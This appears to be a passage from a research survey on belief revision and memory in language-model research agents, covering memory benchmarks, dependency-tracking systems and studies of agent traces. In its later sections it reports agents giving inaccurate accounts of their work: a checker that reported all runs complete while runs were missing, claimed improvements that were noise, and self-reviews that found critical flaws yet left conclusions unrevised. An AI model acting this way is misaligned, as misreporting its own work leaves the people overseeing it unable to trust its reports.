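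Models also differ in how far they update when evidence arrives bit by bit. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures this in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 without reasoning had moved 4.37 decibans towards the truth, and Claude Opus 5 had moved 1.39, the least of any model. These shifts would raise a model's confidence in the truth from 50% to 73% and 58% respectively. A small shift isn't necessarily a fault, because the evidence may have been weak or the model may already have taken it into account.

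It is hard to say whether a real project would resemble the results with gene names or those without. In new research, the model can't know the answer from its training, which makes the 93% result more relevant. But an agent that has worked on a question for weeks has its earlier conclusion in its notes, and that conclusion might make it discount new data much as textbook knowledge does. The experiment can't settle this because every run started afresh, so an agent that saw the reversed data had never seen the original data or reached the original conclusion. The study measures whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence, which is necessary for revising well, but it doesn't test whether an agent revises a conclusion it has already reached.

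### Scores that reward the old answer

The official BAISBench score compares each answer with a fixed answer key, so it can't detect these failures. On the withdrawn data, it still gave the Claude agents 77% of the possible credit. On the reversed data, it penalised agents for following the evidence. Zhang and Li calculated the probability that a run that followed the reversed data would outscore one that did not, counting ties as half. It was 0.11, when it should be close to 1.

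Language models that graded the agents' analyses did no better. They could read each step, including any remark that a gene was missing, but they also had the original key and graded against it. The probability was 0.12 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge and 0.10 with GPT-5.6-Sol. It rose to 0.83 and 0.73 when the instructions added that agreement with the key was not enough, though the judges still gave some credit to agents that kept the old answer after the evidence for it was gone. The agents' own reports were more useful. Agents that followed the reversed data said that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that kept the old answer.

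## Experiments on agents' long-term memory

In the experiments on withdrawn evidence, the model saw the evidence and the correction in the same session. During a project lasting weeks, an agent encounters its earlier conclusions mostly through its memory, and a correction may arrive in a session where nobody mentions the conclusions it affects. Since May 2026, several teams have built tests of this situation. Most concern personal assistants or software releases, and only a small part involves research.

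### How agents write and retrieve memories

Most memory systems work in two steps. After each session, a language model called the writer reads the transcript and a few related older notes, then saves new short notes to a store, each stating a fact or a result. When a new request arrives, the system searches the store and adds the best matches, often about ten, to the prompt of the model that handles the request, so neither model is given the whole store.

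In the cancer-drug example, a request to order the mice could therefore retrieve the mouse plan but not the DNA result, which mentions neither mice nor the compound.

### Memories that go out of date without anyone saying so

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user says something that makes an earlier statement obsolete without openly contradicting it. The two statements appear within up to 150,000 tokens of conversation about other things. In half the scenarios, the conflict is direct, meaning that both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the conflict is propagated, meaning that a change in one fact undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work every day breaks a leg and never mentions the bike again.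 Propagated conflicts are closer to the case where a foundational assumption falls.

Each scenario comes with three questions. For the cyclist, they are:

- Does the user still commute by bike?
- Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds. The second takes the old belief for granted, and the assistant has to object. The third mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so the assistant has to apply the change unprompted.

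| System (all figures in %) | Propagated: asked directly | Propagated: false premise | Propagated: acts on the change | Overall, both kinds of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem, a memory system | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, a memory system | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a memory system. It scored 92%, 30% and 71% on the three questions for direct conflicts, and lower on all three for propagated conflicts. The low scores on false premises are a concern for research agents, because a colleague's request can contain a false premise, as in "since the compound slows breast cancer, please plan the mouse study."

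The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model that scored 8.7% without a memory system. Of the five existing systems, only LightMem improved on that. Chao and colleagues examined where LightMem went wrong, and retrieval was only part of the problem. When a new statement arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old memory in 60.5% of cases, but it marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. Later, on the third kind of question, it usually retrieved the new statement, but even then it answered wrongly 79% of the time.

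The same team designed CUPMem, which does more processing when it writes memories. When a new statement arrives, a model looks for old memories the statement might affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one, or mark it as unresolved. With the same small model, CUPMem raised the overall score to 68%.

Every scenario in STALE contains a change, so the test can't show how often a system would discard a memory that is still true. Some of the propagated conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. The user might instead have been on holiday.

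### A revoked key

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the experiment closest to this report's question. In the experiment, an agent publishes software packages and other objects on request. The agent can check whether a given version of an object passes verification, but each check takes work that it can save by remembering earlier results.

In one simulated history, the user pastes a list of components in the first session. A library called grouse v2 uses a model called aspen v3, and the key onyx v4 signs that model. The agent checks all three, they pass, and the writer records the results. In session 23 the user mentions in passing a security notice that onyx v4 has been revoked. The notice names only the key. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The search finds the record that grouse v2 passed but nothing about onyx v4.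 The agent publishes the library without rechecking it, although it would now fail.

Every record in the store was accurate when the writer saved it. The old result became wrong because of this rule for when a version v passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ … ∧ pass(uₙ)

Here u₁ to uₙ are the versions that v depends on directly, ∧ means "and", and own(v) is true as long as nothing is wrong with v itself. Nothing is wrong with the library or the model, but own(onyx v4) is now false, so onyx v4 fails. That makes aspen v3 fail, which in turn makes grouse v2 fail.

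In the same way, the mouse plan (C3) depends on the conclusion that the compound slows breast cancer growth (C2), and C2 depends on the origin of the cells (A1). But the rule contains no "or", so it can't express that C2 should survive the loss of A1 if a second experiment in confirmed cells also supported C2.

### What a limited window leaves out

Wang and colleagues give a short argument that no model, however capable, can solve this problem from the retrieved records alone. Two stores could be identical except that one also contains a record of the revoked key. A search for grouse v2 would return the same ten records from both, none about the key. The agent would therefore see the same prompt and make the same decision in both cases, or choose with the same odds if it decides partly at random. But it should publish the library unless the key has been revoked. To decide correctly in both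 cases, it has to rerun the check, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The argument applies to any memory that shows each record exactly as stored, whenever the retrieved records omit the failure. Retrieving more records makes this omission less likely, but then the model has to connect the records itself. In the experiments, when the window contained nothing about the failed component, agents with an ordinary memory decided on 657 failing objects without a check and published 645 of them. When the window contained a record about the component, they still published 199 of 318.

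### Recording dependencies when they are in view

The team's own system, Tether, records dependencies when the agent first reaches a verdict. They are easy to see then because, in session 1, the list of components is in the same transcript as the checks. Tether's writer adds one field to each verdict, listing the exact versions the verdict depends on. The field for grouse v2 contains aspen v3, and the field for aspen v3 contains onyx v4.

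Before the agent reads any verdicts, ordinary code follows these links through the whole store. It treats a version as doubtful if that version's verdict is failing or unsettled, or if any record mentions a higher version of the same object. Every passing verdict that depends on a doubtful version, directly or indirectly, then appears to the agent as unsettled. The agent sees neither the links nor the reason. In the example, it checks grouse v2 and holds it back. The computation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

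This is close to what Doyle's truth maintenance system did in 1979, except that a language model writes the justifications. "Unsettled" also matches reopening well, since Tether never turns a pass into a fail. But Tether has no equivalent of Doyle's second justification, so it would withdraw C2 even when another experiment supports it.

Wang and colleagues also tried two other ways of using the same links. When they showed the agent the records behind each verdict and left the reasoning to it, the agent published 2.6% of the objects with an upstream failure, compared with 0.3% for Tether. When they saved the withdrawals permanently in the store, the figure was 2.0%, apparently because later writing steps misread them. A research agent should therefore probably keep its original record of C2 and work out the current status each time it uses C2.

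### Results on FALLOUT

To test this on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a program that generates histories of this kind. Its main dataset has 60 artificial worlds and 720 requests, each to publish three to five objects, totaling 2,903 decisions. Each failure comes at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines, and a notice names only the object that failed. In some cases, the agent gets no notice and discovers the failure through its own check. One language model plays the user from a script and isn't given the hypothesis. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, with reasoning turned off, played every role in the main experiment. The agent's instructions were to reuse what its memory established and check only the rest.

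| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain notes | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 9% | 0.83 |
| Plain notes, with every earlier verdict discarded after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Comparing plain notes with Tether is the most informative, because the two systems differ only in the links and the withdrawals. With plain notes, the agent rarely published an object that had itself failed (1.2%), but it published 55% of the failing objects one step downstream of the failure, 61% of those two steps downstream and 71% of those further away. When both the writer and the agent could see the entire store, the agent published 25% of all objects with an upstream failure, down from 62%, but each prompt contained about eight times as much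 memory text.

The agent was fairly safe with two existing memory systems, A-Mem and Graphiti, because it rechecked nearly everything, even before any failure had occurred. When the instructions in a smaller dataset told it to rely on its memory, it published 37% of the objects with an upstream failure when it used A-Mem, 26% when it used Graphiti and 12% when it used Tether.

Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts that were still correct. It withdrew each one because a higher version of some component had appeared in the store, which Tether treats as a warning even if the old version is fine. A fresh check doesn't clear the warning, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it reads the verdict.

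### Missing links

In the main dataset, the user states each dependency in the same message that asks for the verdict. This makes the links unusually easy for the writer to record, and it recorded 99.8% of them. Wang and colleagues therefore made another dataset in which some dependencies appear in a separate session.

| When the user states the dependency | Links recorded | Published despite an upstream failure |
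|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session before | 84% | 9.4% |
| Two verification sessions after | 66% | 22.1% |

The last figure comes from a small number of worlds, but the cause is clearly missing links. Across the three timings, the agent published 1 of 370 failing objects whose chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 where a link was missing. If the dependency came first, the writer recorded the link only when its search had retrieved the earlier note. If it came afterwards, the writer had to amend an old verdict, and often saved the dependency as a separate fact instead.

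Longer chains are more likely to have a gap. If the store has lost each link independently with probability p, a chain of d links has at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − p)^d. With 10% of links missing, that is 27% for a chain of three. When Wang and colleagues deleted links at random, the rate of unsafe publication was close to this probability multiplied by the rate for plain notes at the same distance.

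Weaker models also missed some of the failures themselves. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as both writer and agent, Tether published 30% of the objects with an upstream failure, compared with 78% for plain notes. The model failed to record 22% of the failures that the user mentioned in passing. Passing mentions also led to errors in a test with 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go. Tether published none of the downstream objects when the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check. But when the user only mentioned an advisory in passing, both memories published about two-thirds of the versions it covered, because the writer seldom identified the affected versions.

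### Research pipelines

One of FALLOUT's three domains is research. Its objects are datasets, protocols, analyses and papers, and a typical notice is that a labelling error affects a protocol. The domain includes 383 decisions about objects with an upstream failure. The agent published the object in 60% of these decisions with plain notes and in 0%, after rounding, with Tether. The rates were 66% and 0% for software, and 59% and 1% for manufacturing.

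These results show that the method also works when the objects have research names. They are weaker evidence about research itself, since the same generator produces all three domains. Wang and colleagues state every dependency explicitly, for example that an analysis uses a certain dataset, and did not test dependencies that a writer would have to infer. Their checking tool also always gives the right answer. An agent that concludes that a compound slows breast cancer has to recognise that the origin of the cells matters, and it has no tool to check whether C2 still passes.

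A result may also stay accurate but support only limited conclusions because of how it was obtained. Pan and Chen (2026), in *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision*, describe two notebooks that both correctly report p = 0.03. In one, the researcher chose the outcome and the stopping rule in advance. In the other, the researcher looked at twenty outcomes and stopped when one became significant, so the result can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. An agent that remembers only the p-value can't distinguish the two cases.

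Pan and Chen's test has 64 types of task in six fields, including clinical research and bioinformatics. In one group of tasks, the agent has to notice whether someone saw the results before fixing the analysis plan. Pan and Chen compared an ordinary graph of events with records in which a program had already worked out such conditions and stated them explicitly. Across four families of models, the explicit records raised the share of correct decisions by 9 to 19 percentage points. The program used rules designed for each type of task, so the gain shows that good records help, but not whether an agent could write them itself.

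### Withdrawals that barely change the answers

Before a fallen assumption can affect an answer through a dependency record, the agent needs the record at the right moment, and it may manage without it. Wang and colleagues found this with PACMI, the truth maintenance system for ordinary-language memories described earlier. PACMI gives each memory one of four states:

- *active*, if it can support current decisions;
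- *needs verification*, if it depends on something that has changed;
- *historical only*, if it mainly records the past;
- *superseded*, if new evidence has directly replaced it.

In the cell-line example, A1 would become superseded, C2 would need verification, and the mouse plan would become historical. PACMI keeps the text of all three, so the agent can later explain why it had planned the study. A simpler system that had a model rewrite old memories instead answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

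The benchmark has 100 cases and 300 questions. In each case, a second memory depends on a first, a third depends on the second, and new evidence replaces the first. When given the annotated links, PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative.

The links contributed little to that result. Without propagation along them, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Removing a step that checks whether a question contains an outdated assumption did far more harm, reducing accuracy to 83%. The links probably mattered little because the test was small. Each case had only six old memories and one new piece of evidence, and the model was given five records at a time. The new evidence was among them 98.7% of the time, so the model could usually work out the consequences without the links.

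FALLOUT gave the opposite result because its stores were larger and the failure was often outside the context window. Together, the two studies suggest that dependency records matter most when a project has more material than the agent can read at one time. PACMI's benchmark has no dependent memories that should be kept because something else supports them, so it can't measure how often agents withdraw such memories needlessly.

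### Detecting a change and repairing its effects

FALLOUT makes repair easy, because a single call to the checking tool settles any doubtful verdict. In research, the agent has to replace the old conclusion with a new one. MemShift, the test in which small models mostly failed to rebuild items such as a person's "important contacts", measures detection and repair separately. Among the items that should change, let m be the share that the memory fails to flag, r the share of flagged items that the model rebuilds correctly, and a the share of unflagged items that are correct anyway. The share of correct items is then:

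(1 − m)r + ma

The benefit of detection is the accuracy on affected items when the memory flags all of them, minus the accuracy when it flags none. When the person redefined some items and a small model rebuilt them, accuracy was slightly lower with flagging than without it, so even perfect detection would not have helped. With exact recomputation, flagging raised accuracy by 38 percentage points, from 62% to 100%. When stronger Claude models did the rebuilding, detection raised accuracy by 30 to 39 points across the three kinds of change that Xu and colleagues tested.

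They also found that dependency records based on the sources a model cites missed 17% of the changed items after ordinary changes to the data, and 32% after a redefinition. Most of the misses involved a data record that became relevant only later, such as a new meeting that made someone an important contact, so the model could not have cited it when it first derived the item. A conclusion like "no one has tested this compound in mice" has the same problem, because the paper that overturns it didn't exist when the agent wrote the conclusion down.

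StateChangeBench focuses on finding the affected conclusions. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short cases with dependency chains of different lengths. In one, a parcel is addressed to Elm Street. The courier label depends on that address, the estimate of a Thursday delivery depends on the label, and an email telling Lena to expect the parcel on Thursday depends on the estimate. When the address changes, the agent should stop relying on the label, the estimate and the email, but keep the record that the parcel includes a handwritten gift note.

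The StateGraph system infers the links between statements from the history. For each possible link, it asks a model whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. Before it withdraws a statement, it also looks for other current evidence for it, which Tether doesn't do.

| System | Correct direct updates | Affected conclusions, one step away | Two steps | Three or more steps |
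|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 74% | 65 | 47 | 31 |
| CUPMem | 83% | 76 | 63 | 49 |
| StateGraph | 85% | 83 | 79 | 75 |

The last three columns give F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed updates and needless withdrawals. CUPMem and StateGraph were about equally good at revising the fact that had changed, but CUPMem's scores fell much faster as the consequences became more distant. StateGraph withdrew 5% of the statements it should have kept, or 21% without the search for other support.

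These figures need more caution than most because the cases are few, the team wrote them itself, and its surviving records don't show how many times it ran each system. StateGraph's inferred links were also mediocre, with an F1 score of 62 against the correct links. Wang and colleagues point out that an error in a link affects the final result only if it changes the status of a conclusion, but it is still a little surprising that these links led to such good revisions. Tether, PACMI and StateGraph also share a first author, Yiqi Wang, and several other contributors, so they are less independent than three separate studies would normally be.

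Another test suggests that existing memory systems can sometimes do this task fairly well if someone points out the change. In *RECON*, Arya (2026) gave systems long criminal, medical and financial case files and asked which conclusions fall when a piece of evidence becomes invalid and which survive on other support. Four memory systems scored between 0.49 and 0.71, while models that had the entire file in their prompt scored between 0.22 and 0.36. One of the four, Mem0, did badly on FALLOUT. The difference may be because Arya's questions include the fact that the evidence has become invalid, whereas FALLOUT's agent receives an ordinary request and has to make the connection itself.

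*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with an agent that leaves a team and comes back after its colleagues have changed the shared plan. The method first uses recorded links to remove memories that a later entry explicitly replaced or revoked. For changes without such a link, one step looks for events during the agent's absence that might undermine something in its memory, and a second step judges each suspected case. On STALE's propagated conflicts, the method scored 89% overall with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 70% for the best alternative in the main comparison. It gave no consistent benefit on another test, in which the updates were explicit.

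TRACE withholds outdated memories but doesn't rebuild them, so it tests detection and leaves repair to the agent. It was also less reliable when the agent had been away longer. In a smaller study, its score fell from 73% in the earliest group of cases to 43% in the latest.

### Re-checking everything or discarding everything

Because dependency records are often incomplete, an agent might instead check every result each time it needs it, or discard all its earlier verdicts whenever anything fails. Both policies were safe on FALLOUT, but they took more checks than Tether. Checking every result let no failing object through and took 4.05 checks per request, while Tether took 2.54, or 37% fewer. Discarding all verdicts was as safe as Tether for objects with an upstream failure but took 32% more checks, because the agent had to redo nearly all the verdicts that the failure hadn't affected.

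FALLOUT probably understates how much checking the discarding policy would require in practice. Its failures come late and close together, while a long project may have a steady stream of small corrections. If each correction puts everything in doubt, the agent ends up checking almost everything all the time. Wang and colleagues also tried discarding only the verdicts that shared a recorded fact with the failed object. This worked one step away from the failure, where the agent published 1.4% of the failing objects, but it published about half of those further away.

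The TRACE experiments compare similar policies for a returning agent whose old memory was still valid in half the test cases and outdated in the rest. Restoring the whole memory kept all the outdated information along with the valid, while starting with an empty memory discarded both. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the outdated information, depending on the model. With two of the three models, the agent with the empty memory still gave more accurate final answers, by about two and four percentage points, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed its loss of valid information.

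*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes a policy between these extremes for agent memories. The system withdraws every item derived from the invalid source at once, then gradually brings in only the replacements that pass validation. This would keep an agent from acting on C2 while reconsidering it, but the system must still be able to identify what came from the invalid source.

The best choice depends on how much effort a check takes and how complete the links are. Wang and colleagues estimate that, in their setting, Tether uses fewer resources than checking everything when a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. Looking up whether a paper has been retracted takes much less effort than most experiments, so an agent may as well do it every time. Repeating the cell experiment could take weeks, so it helps to know that A1's failure doesn't affect C1 or C5.

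When the links were incomplete, Tether let through 9% of the 451 objects with an upstream failure, while discarding everything let through none. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent that can't tolerate a single bad publication should verify everything. A sensible compromise for a research agent might be to use the links to decide what to re-check first, and to re-check all the support for a plan before an expensive or irreversible step such as starting the mouse study.

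## Studies of research agents at work

In the tests of evidence and memory, the experimenters chose which assumption would fail and when, and they knew which conclusions depended on it. Other researchers have read the records of agents doing ordinary research, where mistakes arise on their own. These mistakes are more realistic than planted ones, but it is harder to say what the agent should have done about them, because the reader has to work out what the agent relied on, whether it was false, and whether the agent had a fair chance to notice. Most of the runs are also single tasks that take hours or a few days, so few of them contain both an old conclusion and a known moment when an assumption behind it failed.

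### Turning runs into graphs

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required the agent to follow a procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required it to infer something hidden, such as which ions are in a solution or how a network of resistors is wired. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind the best models of late 2026.

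To study how the agents reasoned, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each of 626 traces (the full records of runs' messages and tool results) into a graph. The model first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements about evidence, or commitments to an answer, and supported each label with a quotation. It then drew arrows between the steps, for example from a result to the hypothesis it contradicts, or from an old hypothesis to its replacement. The team searched the graphs for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

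Suppose an agent thinks a solution contains silver. It adds chloride and gets a white solid, as it would with silver. It then adds ammonia, which should dissolve silver chloride, but the solid stays.

| What the agent does next | Pattern in the graph | Share of traces with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Goes on without using the ammonia result | Evidence ignored | 68% |
| Switches from silver to lead because of the result | Refutation leads to revision | 26% |
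| Submits silver, having revised no hypothesis in the whole run | Beliefs never updated | 71% |

In one real trace, an agent running a molecular simulation gave the program a path to a folder instead of a file. The agent blamed the resulting trouble on the heating rate and kept all six of its hypotheses through three errors. Another agent proposed a molecule whose spectrum should have shown a signal from six hydrogen atoms at a certain point, but the measured signal came from three. The agent noted the discrepancy and submitted the molecule anyway.

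The percentages are not failure rates. An agent is counted as ignoring evidence if it leaves a single result in a trace unused, and a run with many tool calls will often include a result that doesn't matter. This may partly explain why the rate was higher in procedural tasks (82%) than in those that required inference (60%). An agent whose first hypothesis is right also has no reason to update it, so the 71% includes runs in which nothing needed revising. An estimate of how often agents miss an update would have to count only the runs in which evidence had contradicted a hypothesis.

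The breakdown by model comes a little closer to this, because it includes a pattern for contradictions that the agent never resolved.

| Share of traces (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation leads to revision | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction never resolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Evidence ignored | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Beliefs never updated | 57 | 78 | 82 |

Claude's traces contained a revision more often than an unresolved contradiction, though a trace can contain both. This is a better result than you would expect from the headline figures. These numbers fit the overall rate of 26%, but the text of the paper's appendix gives revision rates of only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

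The labelling probably overstates the failures somewhat. The labelling model was instructed to leave out uncertain arrows, and a missing arrow can make evidence look ignored or a belief look unchanged. Three experts reviewed 25 of the graphs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows, but they seem to have judged only those the model had supplied, so they would have been less likely to catch omissions.

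The team also found that agents ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7% of traces. Few conclusions would therefore have had other evidence to support them if one test had proved faulty.

Ríos-García and colleagues also restarted agents partway through earlier runs, with the reasoning and tool calls from the previous attempt already in their history. They used tasks that the agents normally solved 20% to 80% of the time. When the history came from near the end of a failed attempt, success at identifying ions and molecular structures fell to 12% or less, but success on machine-learning tasks stayed at 40% or more. The mistakes in these histories were the agents' own, and agents that inherited them rarely recovered when the task required inference. Some of the drop in the ion task may have occurred because the replayed steps had already used up part of a limited chemical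 sample.

The team concludes that better scaffolds alone can't repair such failures. That conclusion seems too strong. The graphs cover only one of the study's two scaffolds, and neither scaffold kept a dependency record, so the results don't show whether such a record would have helped.

### Untested assumptions and contradicted ideas

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on longer tasks. It scored 119 existing runs from three benchmarks. In 91 runs, an agent had ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test. In 20, it improved the design of a computer chip, and in eight, it tried to shorten the training of a small GPT-style model.

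Their method also builds a graph, but with a stricter rule. An agent's words can state an idea, but only the result of an action the agent carried out can support or contradict it. A language model picks out the statements and actions, quotes each one exactly, and answers narrow questions such as whether a given check tests a given statement, and a program then does the scoring.

Shi and colleagues use the term "reliance" for an assumption that the agent builds on without testing it. In the cell-line example, A1 would be a reliance if the agent had simply trusted the supplier's label. One of their measures is the share of reliances that the agent went on to test. It would be very useful here, but they report it only as part of an average with three other measures of whether beliefs rest on results. That average runs from 0.65 to 0.78 across the six models in the language-model task, and readers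 can't work out from it how many assumptions the agents tested.

They do report separately what agents did about ideas that their own experiments had contradicted:

revision score = contradicted ideas that the agent addressed / all contradicted ideas

An agent addresses a contradicted idea either by changing it so that a later run succeeds or by stating a cause for the failure. It gets no credit for writing "that did not work" and moving on. The count excludes contradictions that the agent traced to a broken run. Only runs with at least five contradicted ideas receive a score.

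| Model | Revision score | Runs with a score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.67 | 6 of 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.62 | 8 of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.60 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 5 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.43 | 12 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 0 of 12 |

The Claude models have almost no scores, apparently because their logs leave out much of their reasoning. The other scores are fairly stable. Scoring the same record again changed its score by a median of 0.04, or 0.08 with a different judging model.

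An agent that drops a refuted idea without explanation gets no credit, although dropping it may be enough for the project. GPT-5.6's score therefore doesn't mean that it kept relying on 57% of the ideas its experiments had contradicted. The score also covers only the contradicted idea. If the agent had built three other experiments on that idea, it could earn full credit for explaining the failure and leave all three unchanged.

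### Building on gains that were not real

Shi and colleagues analysed 460 experiments from the chip designs and the training-speed runs. The logs contain the actual result of each one, so the team could compare what an agent said about an experiment with what had happened. They counted a result as a real improvement if it beat the previous best in that run.

| What the agent concluded | Real improvement, training speed | Real improvement, chip design | Later experiment built on it, training speed | Later experiment built on it, chip design |
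|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Nothing stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the training-speed runs, five out of six improvements that agents claimed were false, mainly because the results were noisy. Rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. The claims were still somewhat informative, since real gains were much rarer among the experiments that agents judged to be failures. In chip design, the experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real gains than those they didn't comment on. Some of the claims may count as false only because the agent meant that a result beat something other than the best so far.

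The agents then built on these claims. Of 324 follow-up experiments in the training-speed runs, 194 (60%) modified or extended a gain that was not real, so they rested on a false assumption. The agents got no message saying so. To find out, an agent would have had to repeat the earlier run and compare the results.

A change that does nothing can often stay in the code without spoiling later experiments, so the 60% isn't the share of work that was wasted. The harm is greater when the agent reasons from the false gain, for instance by trying a stronger version of a change that never helped. Shi and colleagues don't report how often an agent later discovered that a gain was false, or whether it then went back to the experiments based on it. Those figures would show much more directly whether agents revisit old conclusions.

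### How a choice came to look like a rule

The cloth-simulation project that Sun and colleagues describe shows how an assumption can become harder to question as a project goes on. The goal was to fit a cloth simulator to recorded motion and then study how the fitted values change with the simulation's resolution. The original proposal listed six parameters, all above zero, but the agent kept four at zero and searched for good values of only the other two.

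The ten best fits in the project record all lay in the same corner, at the limits of the two-parameter range the agent was searching. This suggests that something outside the range, or one of the fixed parameters, mattered. But the agent proposed to map the same range in more detail.

The senior researcher instead questioned why four of the six parameters were set to zero. Those values were the simulator's defaults, while the reference values for the other two came from published measurements. The lack of a measurement was no reason to set a physical quantity to zero. The corrected plan was to fit all six parameters and keep the two-parameter fit for comparison, which reopened the assumption without declaring it false.

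Because the agent had copied the zeros from run to run, a later reader could easily mistake them for an instruction. When Sun and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the project's files and the two plans, it chose the agent's plan regardless of which came first. It described the zeros as a "standing, human-authorized restriction", although the agent had introduced them. Recording who had introduced the zeros, and why, would have helped as much as listing what depended on them.

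### Worse choices with the project record

Sun and colleagues asked five models to choose between an agent's plan and a researcher's correction in 248 research decisions, some of them from the cloth project. The models made each choice twice, once with the project record from before the correction and once with only the two plans, which Grok 4.6 had written up in the same format. Choosing at random would pick the correction 50% of the time.

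| | Correct with the project record | Correct with only the two plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5% | 63.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2% | 55.8% |
| Human researchers | 73.4% | – |

Every model made worse choices with the record than without it, although the drop for GPT-6 Astra was within the margin of error. Allowing more reasoning helped some models, but their best score with the record was 63.5%.

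The human figure comes from 13 doctoral students and postdocs who had no connection with the projects. They read the same records and could ask an AI assistant to explain them. The assistant probably doesn't account for their lead, because by default it was GPT-5.6 Terra, the model with the lowest score.

Long inputs can reduce a model's accuracy by themselves, but the content of the records probably matters more. A record contains the agent's explanations as well as its results, and some of the explanations are false. The clearest case is the project with the faulty scoring program, where Opus 5 at first trusted a false claim in the progress note. When asked to reconsider, it recognised the mistake and switched to the researcher's plan. It switched back when asked again, arguing that the same grading code had produced sensible scores on another set of programming problems, but the project's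 files show that the two sets used different code. When the team later regraded the small model's original outputs, 70 of the 480 answers that had scored zero were correct.

Sun and colleagues collected 120 trial answers per case from the same five models and kept almost only cases where the answers varied. This removed decisions the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. The human readers' answers played no part in the selection. The gap between people and models could therefore be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

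The other effect matters more for the comparison with and without the record. Every case comes from a decision that the agent got wrong, at least in the researcher's judgement, so the agent that kept the notes favoured the losing plan. If the set had included decisions that the agent got right, the notes would have pointed to the better plan, and reading them might well have helped. The study therefore shows that a model tends to adopt a mistake in the notes it reads, not that project records make models worse at research. An agent faces the same situation when an old assumption in its own notes has failed.

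Code can also carry a mistake forward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-up papers to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed from their own work. An agent running on Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but its launch script included them in only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished. The program took its list from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete while four planned runs were missing. The agent kept relying on that result in later reviews of its work.

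### Finding a flaw and keeping the conclusion

The agents in the zeros and completion checker cases never noticed the problem. Often, though, an agent does notice a problem but changes little. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs by hand and found what they call insufficient backtracking in 34. In these runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement, then wrote the shortfall down or settled for a weaker solution. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had a method that beat the standard one on part of the data but did worse on the full dataset and on all three new materials the agent tried. After substantial efforts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper around these results.

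That agent's beliefs were accurate, since it reported that the method had fallen short, but it failed at the last of the four steps, changing the plan. How serious this is depends on the assignment. A scientist may reasonably publish a negative result, but these agents were told to reach specific goals and had no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs on 100 tasks drawn mostly from recent papers, using eight combinations of model and scaffold. At the end of each run, the agent reviewed its own report. In 82.5% of runs, it found a critical flaw during this review but still reported its conclusion unrevised. In 60.8%, it left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

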